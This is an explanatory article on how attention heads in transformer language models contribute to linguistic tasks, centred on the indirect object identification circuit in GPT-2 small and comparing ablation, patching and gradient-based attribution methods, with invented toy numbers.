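# How attention heads' contributions vary across linguistic tasks in language models

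## What an attention head does and what it means for its role to vary

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces longer text by repeatedly picking a token, appending it and predicting the next one. Almost all language models today are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP block, which processes each token's position separately.

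Training fixes the weights, the numbers inside all these parts. They then stay the same whether the prompt is a sum, a story or a line of code, and every head runs on every prompt. A head's contribution to the answer can still differ greatly between prompts, and it isn't obvious when such a difference means the head is doing a different job. Deciding that requires knowing exactly what a head computes.

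### Inside one head

Most of this research uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each attention head and MLP block then takes the stream as input and adds its output back in. Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" the stream, by which they mean matrix multiplication and vector addition. What a component adds stays in the stream unless a later one cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore easily use separate parts of the stream and never interact.

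In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, head $h$ in layer $l$ adds this vector at position $i$:

$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a^{l,h}_{i,j}\; x^{l-1}_j\, W^{l,h}_V W^{l,h}_O$$

Here $x^{l-1}_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer, and the $a_{i,j}$ are attention weights, which come from

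$$a^{l,h}_{i}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x^{l-1}_i W^{l,h}_Q\,\big(X^{l-1}_{\le i} W^{l,h}_K\big)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $X_{\le i}$ stacks the stream vectors of all positions up to $i$, and $d_h$ is the head's own dimension.

The second formula determines where the head attends. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the current position's vector into a query, and $W_K$ turns every available position's vector into a key. A large dot product between the query and a key means a good match, and the softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The first formula determines what the head writes. $W_V$ compresses each attended vector into the head's small space, $W_O$ expands it again, and the head adds up the results, weighted by attention.

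The two operations are separable, so once the attention weights are given, the head's output depends only on the vectors it attends to. Elhage and colleagues found that in one-layer models, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head writes the same thing when it attends to "keep", whether the current token is "in" or "at".

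Deeper models don't have this limit because later heads can use the output of earlier ones. An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries or keys, which changes where the later head attends, or its values, which changes what information it moves.

After the last layer $L$, the residual vector at the final position $n$ is simply the sum of everything that went in:

$$x^{L}_n = x^{0}_n+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{Attn}^{l,h}_n+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{MLP}^{l}_n$$

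In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the sum has 144 head terms, 12 MLP terms and the embedding. Multiplying the sum by the matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, called its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since multiplication distributes over a sum, each head adds its own amount to each logit. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John", it raises the logit difference between them by 1.5.

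That arithmetic is slightly simplified, because real models rescale the final vector before applying $W_U$, and the scale depends on all the terms together. The share also leaves out any effect the head has indirectly, by changing the input of later components.

### Indirect object identification

The best-known worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which analyzes how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

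Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model's mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, which makes the right name roughly 35 times as probable. The model assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but this compares only two names, and the right name's average probability was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it uses a stricter criterion.

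The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads. It works roughly as follows.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and output its position. Induction heads provide the same information indirectly. Previous-token heads have already recorded at "and" that the token before it was "John", so induction heads at the second "John" can match that record and attend to "and". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that when a token recurs, they promote the token that followed it last time. In IOI that would mean promoting "and", which doesn't help with the task, but their output also contains the position of the first "John", which does.

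At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by swapping in these heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that position had a much larger effect. When the name was random but the position was right, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the name was right but the position was reversed, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured "John".

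The signals enter the queries of the name mover heads, which also act at "to", and lower these heads' attention to "John". Most of their attention then goes to "Mary" (0.59 on average), and name movers copy what they attend to. Negative name movers attend the same way but write with the opposite sign, so they lower the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later traced the behavior of one of the two, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), to a general mechanism that suppresses tokens that earlier layers are about to repeat.

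The last group, the backup name movers, was found by accident. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now supplied the answer.

| Class | Heads in GPT-2 small | Acts at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" | position of the first "John" |
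| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "and" | first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | "and" | position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | the name and position to avoid |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
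| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | varies | little, until the name movers are gone |

The labels simplify what the heads do. L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 have blurry attention patterns, and only four of the eight backup heads resemble name movers in normal operation. The circuit is also incomplete. On its own it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit's logit difference differ from the model's by as much as 3.09. The account also leaves out the MLP blocks, which the model needs. When all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed, the logit difference is −1.1.

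### Head numbers mean nothing outside their model

There is no reason to expect the head labelled "L9H9" in one model to have the same role as L9H9 in another. A layer's attention output is a sum over its heads, so the order of the heads doesn't matter. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that a layer computes exactly the same function if its heads are shuffled along with their matrices. Where heads share keys and values in groups, the shuffling has to respect the groups. The order of layers does matter, because they run in sequence. Still, *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring unfamiliar models through their attention maps, also treats layer numbers as having no fixed meaning across models of different depths.

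The same kinds of head can appear in different models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the IOI circuit from GPT-2 small again in the larger GPT-2 Medium, with mover heads including L15H14 and L16H15 and a negative mover head at L19H1. The match was loose, though, because L19H1 attends only to the second mention of the subject, while its counterparts in GPT-2 small attend to the indirect object.

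Training the same architecture again from a new random start also gives different heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this up to 50 times per architecture and compared each head's attention patterns with those of its best match in the same layer of the other runs. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers were the least reproducible, which matters because S-inhibition heads and similar heads tend to be there.

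### Three things that can vary

With its weights fixed, a head is a function that always gives the same output vector for the same input vectors. A head "changing its role" must therefore mean something other than a change in this function, and it could mean three things.

One thing that can vary is where the head attends. This changes with every prompt, but a name mover that attends to "Mary" in one sentence and "Susan" in the next is following the same rule, so its role hasn't changed. A more significant change is when a head is active on some text and inactive on the rest. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes this in a one-layer model, where the head copies from the context after certain trigger tokens. After all other tokens, its attention goes to a position that carries almost no content, so the head adds almost nothing. Something similar happens in larger models. *Identifying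 and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment on three heads of Llama-2-7B, in which the effect of zeroing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

A head's role can also vary in what it writes. Its value-output matrix is fixed, so its output can change only if its attention changes or the content at the attended positions does. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) used prompts that stated which connections exist in a small graph, with an instruction that specified which of these facts the model should report. They switched the model from one fact to another by adding a vector to its early activations, without changing the prompt. After this switch, the same later heads responded to different facts.

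The remaining possibility is that later components use the head's output differently. Induction heads, for example, promote the next token on repeated random text, while in IOI the S-inhibition heads pick up a position from them. Merullo and colleagues found a clearer example in GPT-2 Medium. On a task about the colours of objects, the inhibition head L12H3 still attends to the colour words and writes against them, but its output doesn't steer the mover heads as it does in IOI. Mohapatra and Bassett measured this kind of change directly in Falcon-H1-1.5B. The same perturbation to one head changed a later head more than twice as much under one instruction as under another, although both prompts contained the same graph facts.

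Claims about where a head attends, how much it contributes, and what role it plays need different evidence. An attention map bears only on where a head attends, and it can mislead even there. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which drastically altering attention left the predictions unchanged. A change in a head's measured contribution also doesn't prove that its role has changed. A name mover that puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" instead of 0.5 will contribute more while doing the same thing.

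### Modular and distributed

A related question is whether each task has its own components. "Modular" and "distributed" are used loosely here, and the clearest way to define them is by what should happen when someone removes parts of the model.

If computation is modular, removing the components that task A relies on should damage A and spare B, and removing those that B relies on should do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, and Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use it as their criterion in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. Both results are necessary because, if the only finding is that a removal damages A and spares B, A may just be the more fragile task.

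If computation is distributed, A and B draw on many of the same components, and removing A's set should hurt B as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, turn the contrast into a number. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the accuracy that task A loses when one removes task B's circuit. For a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks, the specificity gap of A is then

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

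Suppose removing the IOI circuit lowers IOI accuracy by 60 points. If removing other tasks' circuits lowers IOI accuracy by 10 points on average, the gap is 50 points and the IOI circuit looks like a module. If removing those circuits lowers it by 58 points, the gap is 2 points and the "IOI circuit" consists mostly of parts the model needs for any task.

Either conclusion applies only to the kind of component removed. Saha and colleagues point out that two independent computations can each be spread over every neuron in a layer and still occupy separate directions in the space those neurons span. Removing neurons would then damage both computations, while removing the directions used by one would leave the other intact. Similarly, two tasks might use all the same heads but different directions in those heads' outputs.

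## Measuring one head's contribution

A researcher can measure what one attention head adds to an answer by reading the head's output directly, removing it, swapping in its output from another prompt, estimating the effect of that swap from gradients, or looking only at the weights. These methods often give different numbers for the same head on the same prompt, so a claim that a head contributes more to one task than to another means little unless the method is stated.

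A toy example shows the differences. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that only three heads in a model affect the answer, and that the model reads two prompts that differ by one word:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The earliest head, the inhibitor, marks the name that occurs twice and adds nothing to either name's logit. The mover then attends to the other name and adds 3 to its logit. The last head, the backup, attends to the same name as the mover, but the mover's output weakens that attention. The backup therefore adds 2.5 minus two-thirds of the mover's contribution, so it normally adds 0.5. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.5 on the first prompt and −3.5 on the second.

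### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution takes one head's term from the final residual stream and calculates what it adds to each logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write a head's direct effect on the correct next token $t$ as

$$\text{DE}_h = W[t]^{\top} C^{h}$$

where $C^h$ is the head's output at the last position, and $W$ combines the unembedding matrix with a linear approximation of the final normalisation. For a logit difference, one subtracts the wrong token's row of $W$ from the right token's. A single run of the model gives the value for every head.

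In the toy model, direct attribution gives the mover a score of 3, the backup 0.5 and the inhibitor 0. It misses the inhibitor's indirect effect, since the mover and the backup couldn't pick a name without the inhibitor. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, add that the method gets worse farther from the output. They think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

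### Ablation

Removing a head and running the rest of the model also measures the head's indirect effects. Kadem and Zheng trace the technique to a 2019 study that removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, one at a time. Most of them hardly mattered, and the heads with the highest attention weights weren't necessarily the important ones. The method requires one pass over the test prompts per head, which takes a lot of compute in a model with a thousand heads.

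Something has to take the place of the missing output, and there are three common choices.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant, and zero is an arbitrary substitute for it.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes only what varies among those prompts, so the choice of prompts matters a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had used ordinary indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, the average would still have carried the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what they wanted to remove.

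Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on some other text. The replacement is an output the head really produces, but the result depends on which text is sampled.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can all disturb the final normalisation. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the normalisation scales up everything left in it. Rushing and Nanda tested this on one head of Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. Zeroing another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been increasing it.

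Ahmad and colleagues make a more basic objection, which is that nobody controls how much signal an ablation removes. They take a pair of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one, and look at one unit's activation on each. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ the partner prompt's activation minus the current one's. Setting the unit to a value $v$ then gives a "dose" of

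$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the normal state, 0 removes the signal that separates the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with the partner's.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit has activation 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which is four times as strong as the opposite signal. Zeroing it on the false statement gives +4, which makes the correct signal four times as strong instead of removing it. Mean ablation does better because its dose is near 0 on average, but the dose can still be far from 0 for individual pairs. Ahmad and colleagues worked mostly with single neurons, but the same arithmetic applies to a head's output along any one direction.

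The choice of replacement can matter much less when researchers remove whole circuits and measure accuracy. Li and Subramani ablated circuits of heads and MLP blocks with zeros and then with averages, and the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97.

### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen ablation can understate a head's contribution, because later components may compensate for the loss. In the toy model, removing the mover takes away 3, but the backup's contribution rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so the logit difference falls only from 3.5 to 2.5. Ablation therefore gives the mover a score of 1, while direct attribution gives it 3. Removing both heads lowers the logit difference by 3.5, more than twice the sum of the drops from removing each head alone (1 and 0.5).

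Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. For the mover, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup name movers came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

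The effect in IOI is large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell only about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Wang and colleagues had reported a 5% drop with their own prompts and ablation. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held these heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. They describe such backups as dormant, but the heads already contributed 0.57 of the original 2.57 before any removal.

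The results are messier on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data, and repeated the experiment in other models. For many heads in later layers, removal triggered self-repair, but on average this restored only part of the head's effect. The amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved after the removal. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation, and some of the rest to what they call erasure neurons. These are MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the output is gone. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3.

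Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too irregular to have one simple explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think it does have one. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they took the one or two neurons that carried most of the signal for judging a statement true or false, and weakened or reversed that signal in steps. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit $r$ and found that it mostly followed a straight line:

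$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning that the unit supported the answer more (or opposed it less) as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the doses in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, which suggests that the units changed gradually rather than staying flat and then jumping once the signal was weak enough. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

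The toy backup also follows one rule throughout, and its output changes because its input does. If real backup heads are similar, a rise in their contribution after an ablation isn't evidence that their role has changed. However, the straight-line relationship holds only within the normal range of activations, and the evidence covers just two tasks. The two teams also disagree about how much normalisation matters. It explains at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. The difference in interventions may account for part of the disagreement, since swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deleting it does.

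Self-repair also makes backup heads hard to detect, because removing one from an intact model changes little. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for chance. However, a researcher must already know which heads to remove for the second measurement. Across twelve tests that also covered other mechanisms, the ranking's average correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

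### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a paired prompt, so what it measures is the difference between two specific inputs. In the notation of Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, slightly simplified, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$c(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x \mid a_h \leftarrow a_h(x')) - \mathcal{L}(x)\big]$$

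Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ its partner, $a_h$ the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the measure of interest, such as the logit difference. A negative value means the swap made the answer worse.

Patching the toy inhibitor with its output from the second prompt makes it mark "Mary" as the repeated name. This flips the answer and lowers the logit difference by 7, from 3.5 to −3.5, even though direct attribution scored this head at 0. Patching the mover makes it add 3 to "John" instead of "Mary", but self-repair still occurs. The backup responds by adding 4.5 to "Mary", so the logit difference falls by only 2, to 1.5.

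The result also depends on the second prompt, which differs between IOI studies. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swapped the two names, which reverses the right answer. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) changed the second "John" to a third name, which leaves John and Mary about equally likely. With a third name, the inhibitor in the toy model would have nothing to mark, and it would score 3.5 instead of 7. Numbers from the two kinds of pair therefore aren't comparable, even for the same head in the same model.

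Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes, and used it to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the answer. They first patched each head's direct route to the logits, which identified the name movers and the negative name movers. Then they patched each head's route into the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. For the toy mover, patching only the direct route gives a drop of 6, because the backup's output stays the same.

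Both kinds of patching are slow. Activation patching needs a separate run for every head and prompt pair, and the number of routes grows much faster than the number of heads. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards.

### Estimating patching from gradients

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. It multiplies the change in a head's output by the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$, which is the rate at which the answer changes when that output changes slightly:

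$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[(a_h(x')-a_h(x))^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial a_h}\right]$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair are enough to estimate every component's contribution at once. The estimate is exact if the answer depends linearly on the head's output, as it does for the toy mover, but fails where the dependence is nonlinear.

Suppose the inhibitor's mark is so strong that the mover already puts nearly all its attention on "Mary". Making the mark slightly stronger or weaker then has almost no effect, so the gradient is almost zero. Attribution patching therefore scores the inhibitor at about 0, even though actually patching it would lower the task metric by 7.

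Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, to fix this problem. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. In the version that Li and Subramani use for whole components, the score is

$$\hat c_{\text{IG}}(h)=(a_h(x')-a_h(x))^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\big)}{\partial a_h}$$

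where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. Somewhere between the prompts the mover's attention has to shift from one name to the other, and there the gradient isn't zero. Five steps are usually enough, which makes the method about five times as expensive as plain attribution patching in theory.

To test EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small and replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from the altered prompt. Circuits from EAP-IG preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from the plain gradient, though circuits from real activation patching were sometimes better than both. Because EAP-IG still scores heads in the intact model, it can't detect backup heads. In the test by Gong and colleagues, it ranked a known backup head above another head only 58% of the time.

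Relevance patching (RelP) solves the gradient problem differently. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho_h$:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[(a_h(x')-a_h(x))^{\top}\rho_h\big]$$

The coefficient comes from a modified backward pass that treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants. This takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

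Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the real values, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream, so these results are less informative about attention heads.

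If RelP's modified rules treat attention weights as constants, its scores also leave out any effect one head has on where another attends. In the toy model, the inhibitor therefore scores 0, and the mover scores 6 because the backup's reaction isn't counted. In the real IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' attention, so RelP should underestimate their contribution.

In the toy model the methods give these drops in the logit difference (for direct attribution, the amount that the head adds to it):

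| Method | Inhibitor | Mover | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Zero ablation | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Activation patching | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | about 0 | 2 | 1 |
| RelP | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The inhibitor is the most important head by two of the methods and the least important by the other three.

### EAP-IG and RelP disagree

Real models show the same kind of disagreement. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Both methods are meant to estimate activation patching, but the mean rank correlation between their component scores on the same example was only 0.36. The correlation was higher in the Llama models (0.39 to 0.61) than in the Gemma models (0.13 to 0.42).

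Each task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23. If each circuit had 20 components, they would share seven or eight. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, which would mean sharing about 14 of 20. The choice of method therefore affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did.

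EAP-IG's circuits resemble one another largely because it rates MLP blocks highly on every task. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, attention heads make up 5% of the EAP-IG circuit and 81% of the RelP circuit. A researcher using only EAP-IG would therefore conclude that heads hardly matter for IOI in this model, while one using only RelP would conclude the opposite. The difference is smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, where the figures are 65% and 60%.

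A comparison between tasks therefore has to use the same method for every task. Even then, a difference that appears under only one method may come from what that method fails to measure.

### Inferring function from weights

A description based on a head's weights doesn't depend on a choice of test sentences. Wang and colleagues used the weights to check that name movers copy names. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value-output matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates the head's output when it attends only to that name. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the figure was 98% when the sign of the matrix was reversed.

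The check takes little compute, but it shows only what a head would write if it attended to a name, not whether the head attends to one in a given sentence or whether later components use its output.

Ahmad and colleagues tested how far such labels can mislead. They searched the weights of their four models for units that promote or suppress words like "true", "false" and "wrong". Most of the units they found were MLP neurons, but some were parts of attention heads. Judging by the labels, all of these units should help the model classify statements as true or false, but only one or two per model reliably did. The others had no measurable effect or pushed the model away from the correct answer.

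The weights were better at showing which units are connected. The more closely a unit's input weights matched what the key neurons write, the more strongly the unit responded to those neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the match didn't show whether the unit would support or oppose them.

### Attention patterns and causal effects

Attention patterns are an even more tempting shortcut, since they are easy to plot and often look meaningful. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested whether heads with the expected patterns contribute to a task. The study used three models with about a billion active parameters each and four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), naming a year later than a given one, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city. For each task, Xu identified the heads with the expected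 patterns and replaced their outputs with averages. Xu then compared most of the effects for task-specific patterns with the effects of removing random heads from the same layers.

The table shows how many percentage points of IOI accuracy each model gained or lost when Xu removed the heads with a given pattern.

| Pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
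| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Pythia 1B has the most striking name mover of the three models, a head that attends about 20 times as much to the right name as to the wrong one. Yet accuracy rose slightly when Xu removed this head and the four next-best name movers. According to Xu, earlier layers have already determined the answer, and these heads attend to the right name as a result.

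On the city task, Xu removed the five heads in Pythia 1B that attended most selectively to the correct city, and accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. Each of the five also lowered accuracy on its own. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the prompt and only secondarily to the city.

Some of the study's claims should be treated with caution. Xu stresses that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share both the same most important pattern and the same effect size, but effect sizes almost never match exactly, and previous-token heads mattered most for three of the four tasks in OLMoE. The random comparison is also weak for heads in the first layer. On the sequence task in OLMo 1B, removing the selected heads lowered performance by 81 points, while removing random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name higher in IOI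 only 57% of the time, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured, so the prompts or the scoring must differ.

The main finding doesn't depend on these details, because one group of heads with the right pattern but no useful effect is enough to show that the pattern alone doesn't prove heads are useful. Xu recommends removing the selected heads one at a time, since a group can include both heads that help and heads that hurt.

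A head's measured contribution also depends on the metric. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its IOI accuracy unchanged, but the logit difference, the margin by which the model favors the right answer, fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Accuracy alone would not have shown the effect of these heads.

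## What happens when names, words or sentence templates are substituted

A human reader would complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" the same way if Mary came first, if "and" became "alongside" or if an extra sentence separated the two clauses. Researchers make changes like these to test whether a circuit describes how a model does the task or only how it handles one style of prompt. In 2024 the evidence favoured a general circuit, because GPT-2 small seemed to use the same 26 heads for indirect object identification (IOI) even on altered prompts. Researchers have since compared the connections between heads, and what passes along them, and found much more variation.

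### Repeating both names

The simple rule for IOI, dropping the name that occurs twice, gives no answer when both names occur twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) creates this situation with DoubleIO prompts, which add "Mary was happy" between the two clauses so that the indirect object also appears twice. Its TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears more often than John. A circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should then answer "John".

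GPT-2 small did worse on the new prompts but still favored the correct name on average. Its mean logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 on DoubleIO, which still makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", and to 1.23 on TripleIO. Surprisingly, the original circuit did better on these prompts than the full model when Nainani and colleagues ran it on its own, replacing everything outside it with average activations.

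| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit rebuilt for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | (same as original) |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A circuit that outperforms the model can't be an accurate account of it. Nainani's team traced the gap in performance to the test procedure and named the effect S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject, "John".

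In the full model, duplicate-token and induction heads mark both the second "Mary" and the second "John" as repeated, so the S-inhibition head L8H6 attends to both about equally. But the original circuit connects only the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads, because base IOI prompts repeat no other name. Averaging out everything outside the circuit therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated. In the isolated circuit, L8H6 attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary", and the name movers avoid "John". Since "John" is the wrong answer in every prompt, the ablation itself supplies the information needed to choose "Mary".

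Some heads behave much the same either way. L7H3 and L7H9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model still tends to score the right name higher.

To explain what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths from the repeated "Mary". This added 10 connections to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. They searched the model for other heads with a comparable effect and found none, so the new circuits contain exactly the same heads as the original. The original connections make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit (110 of 120) and 85% of the TripleIO circuit (110 of 130).

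The circuits differ more than these figures suggest. The added connections work against the right answer because they carry the signal that makes the S-inhibition heads suppress "Mary". L8H6 counts as a shared node even though it now splits its attention between two names. The rebuilt circuits reproduce only about 77% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% for the original circuit on its own prompts, so something else may be missing.

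Even on DoubleIO prompts, the previous-token head L2H2 attends much more to whichever name comes first, although the order shouldn't matter. Both the model and the rebuilt circuit do better when the indirect object comes first. Nainani and colleagues suspected that L2H2 helps determine which repeated name the model suppresses, but they did not establish how.

### Replacing "and"

Wang and colleagues found that, in the IOI circuit, the repeated name's position matters more than the name itself. This finding leaves open whether "position" means a count of tokens from the start of the sentence or a place relative to some other word.

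*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found evidence that GPT-2 small relies on whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and" in IOI prompts. Replacing "and" with "alongside" hurt the model's performance, although the sentence means the same. When the prompt was changed in three other ways at once but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained.

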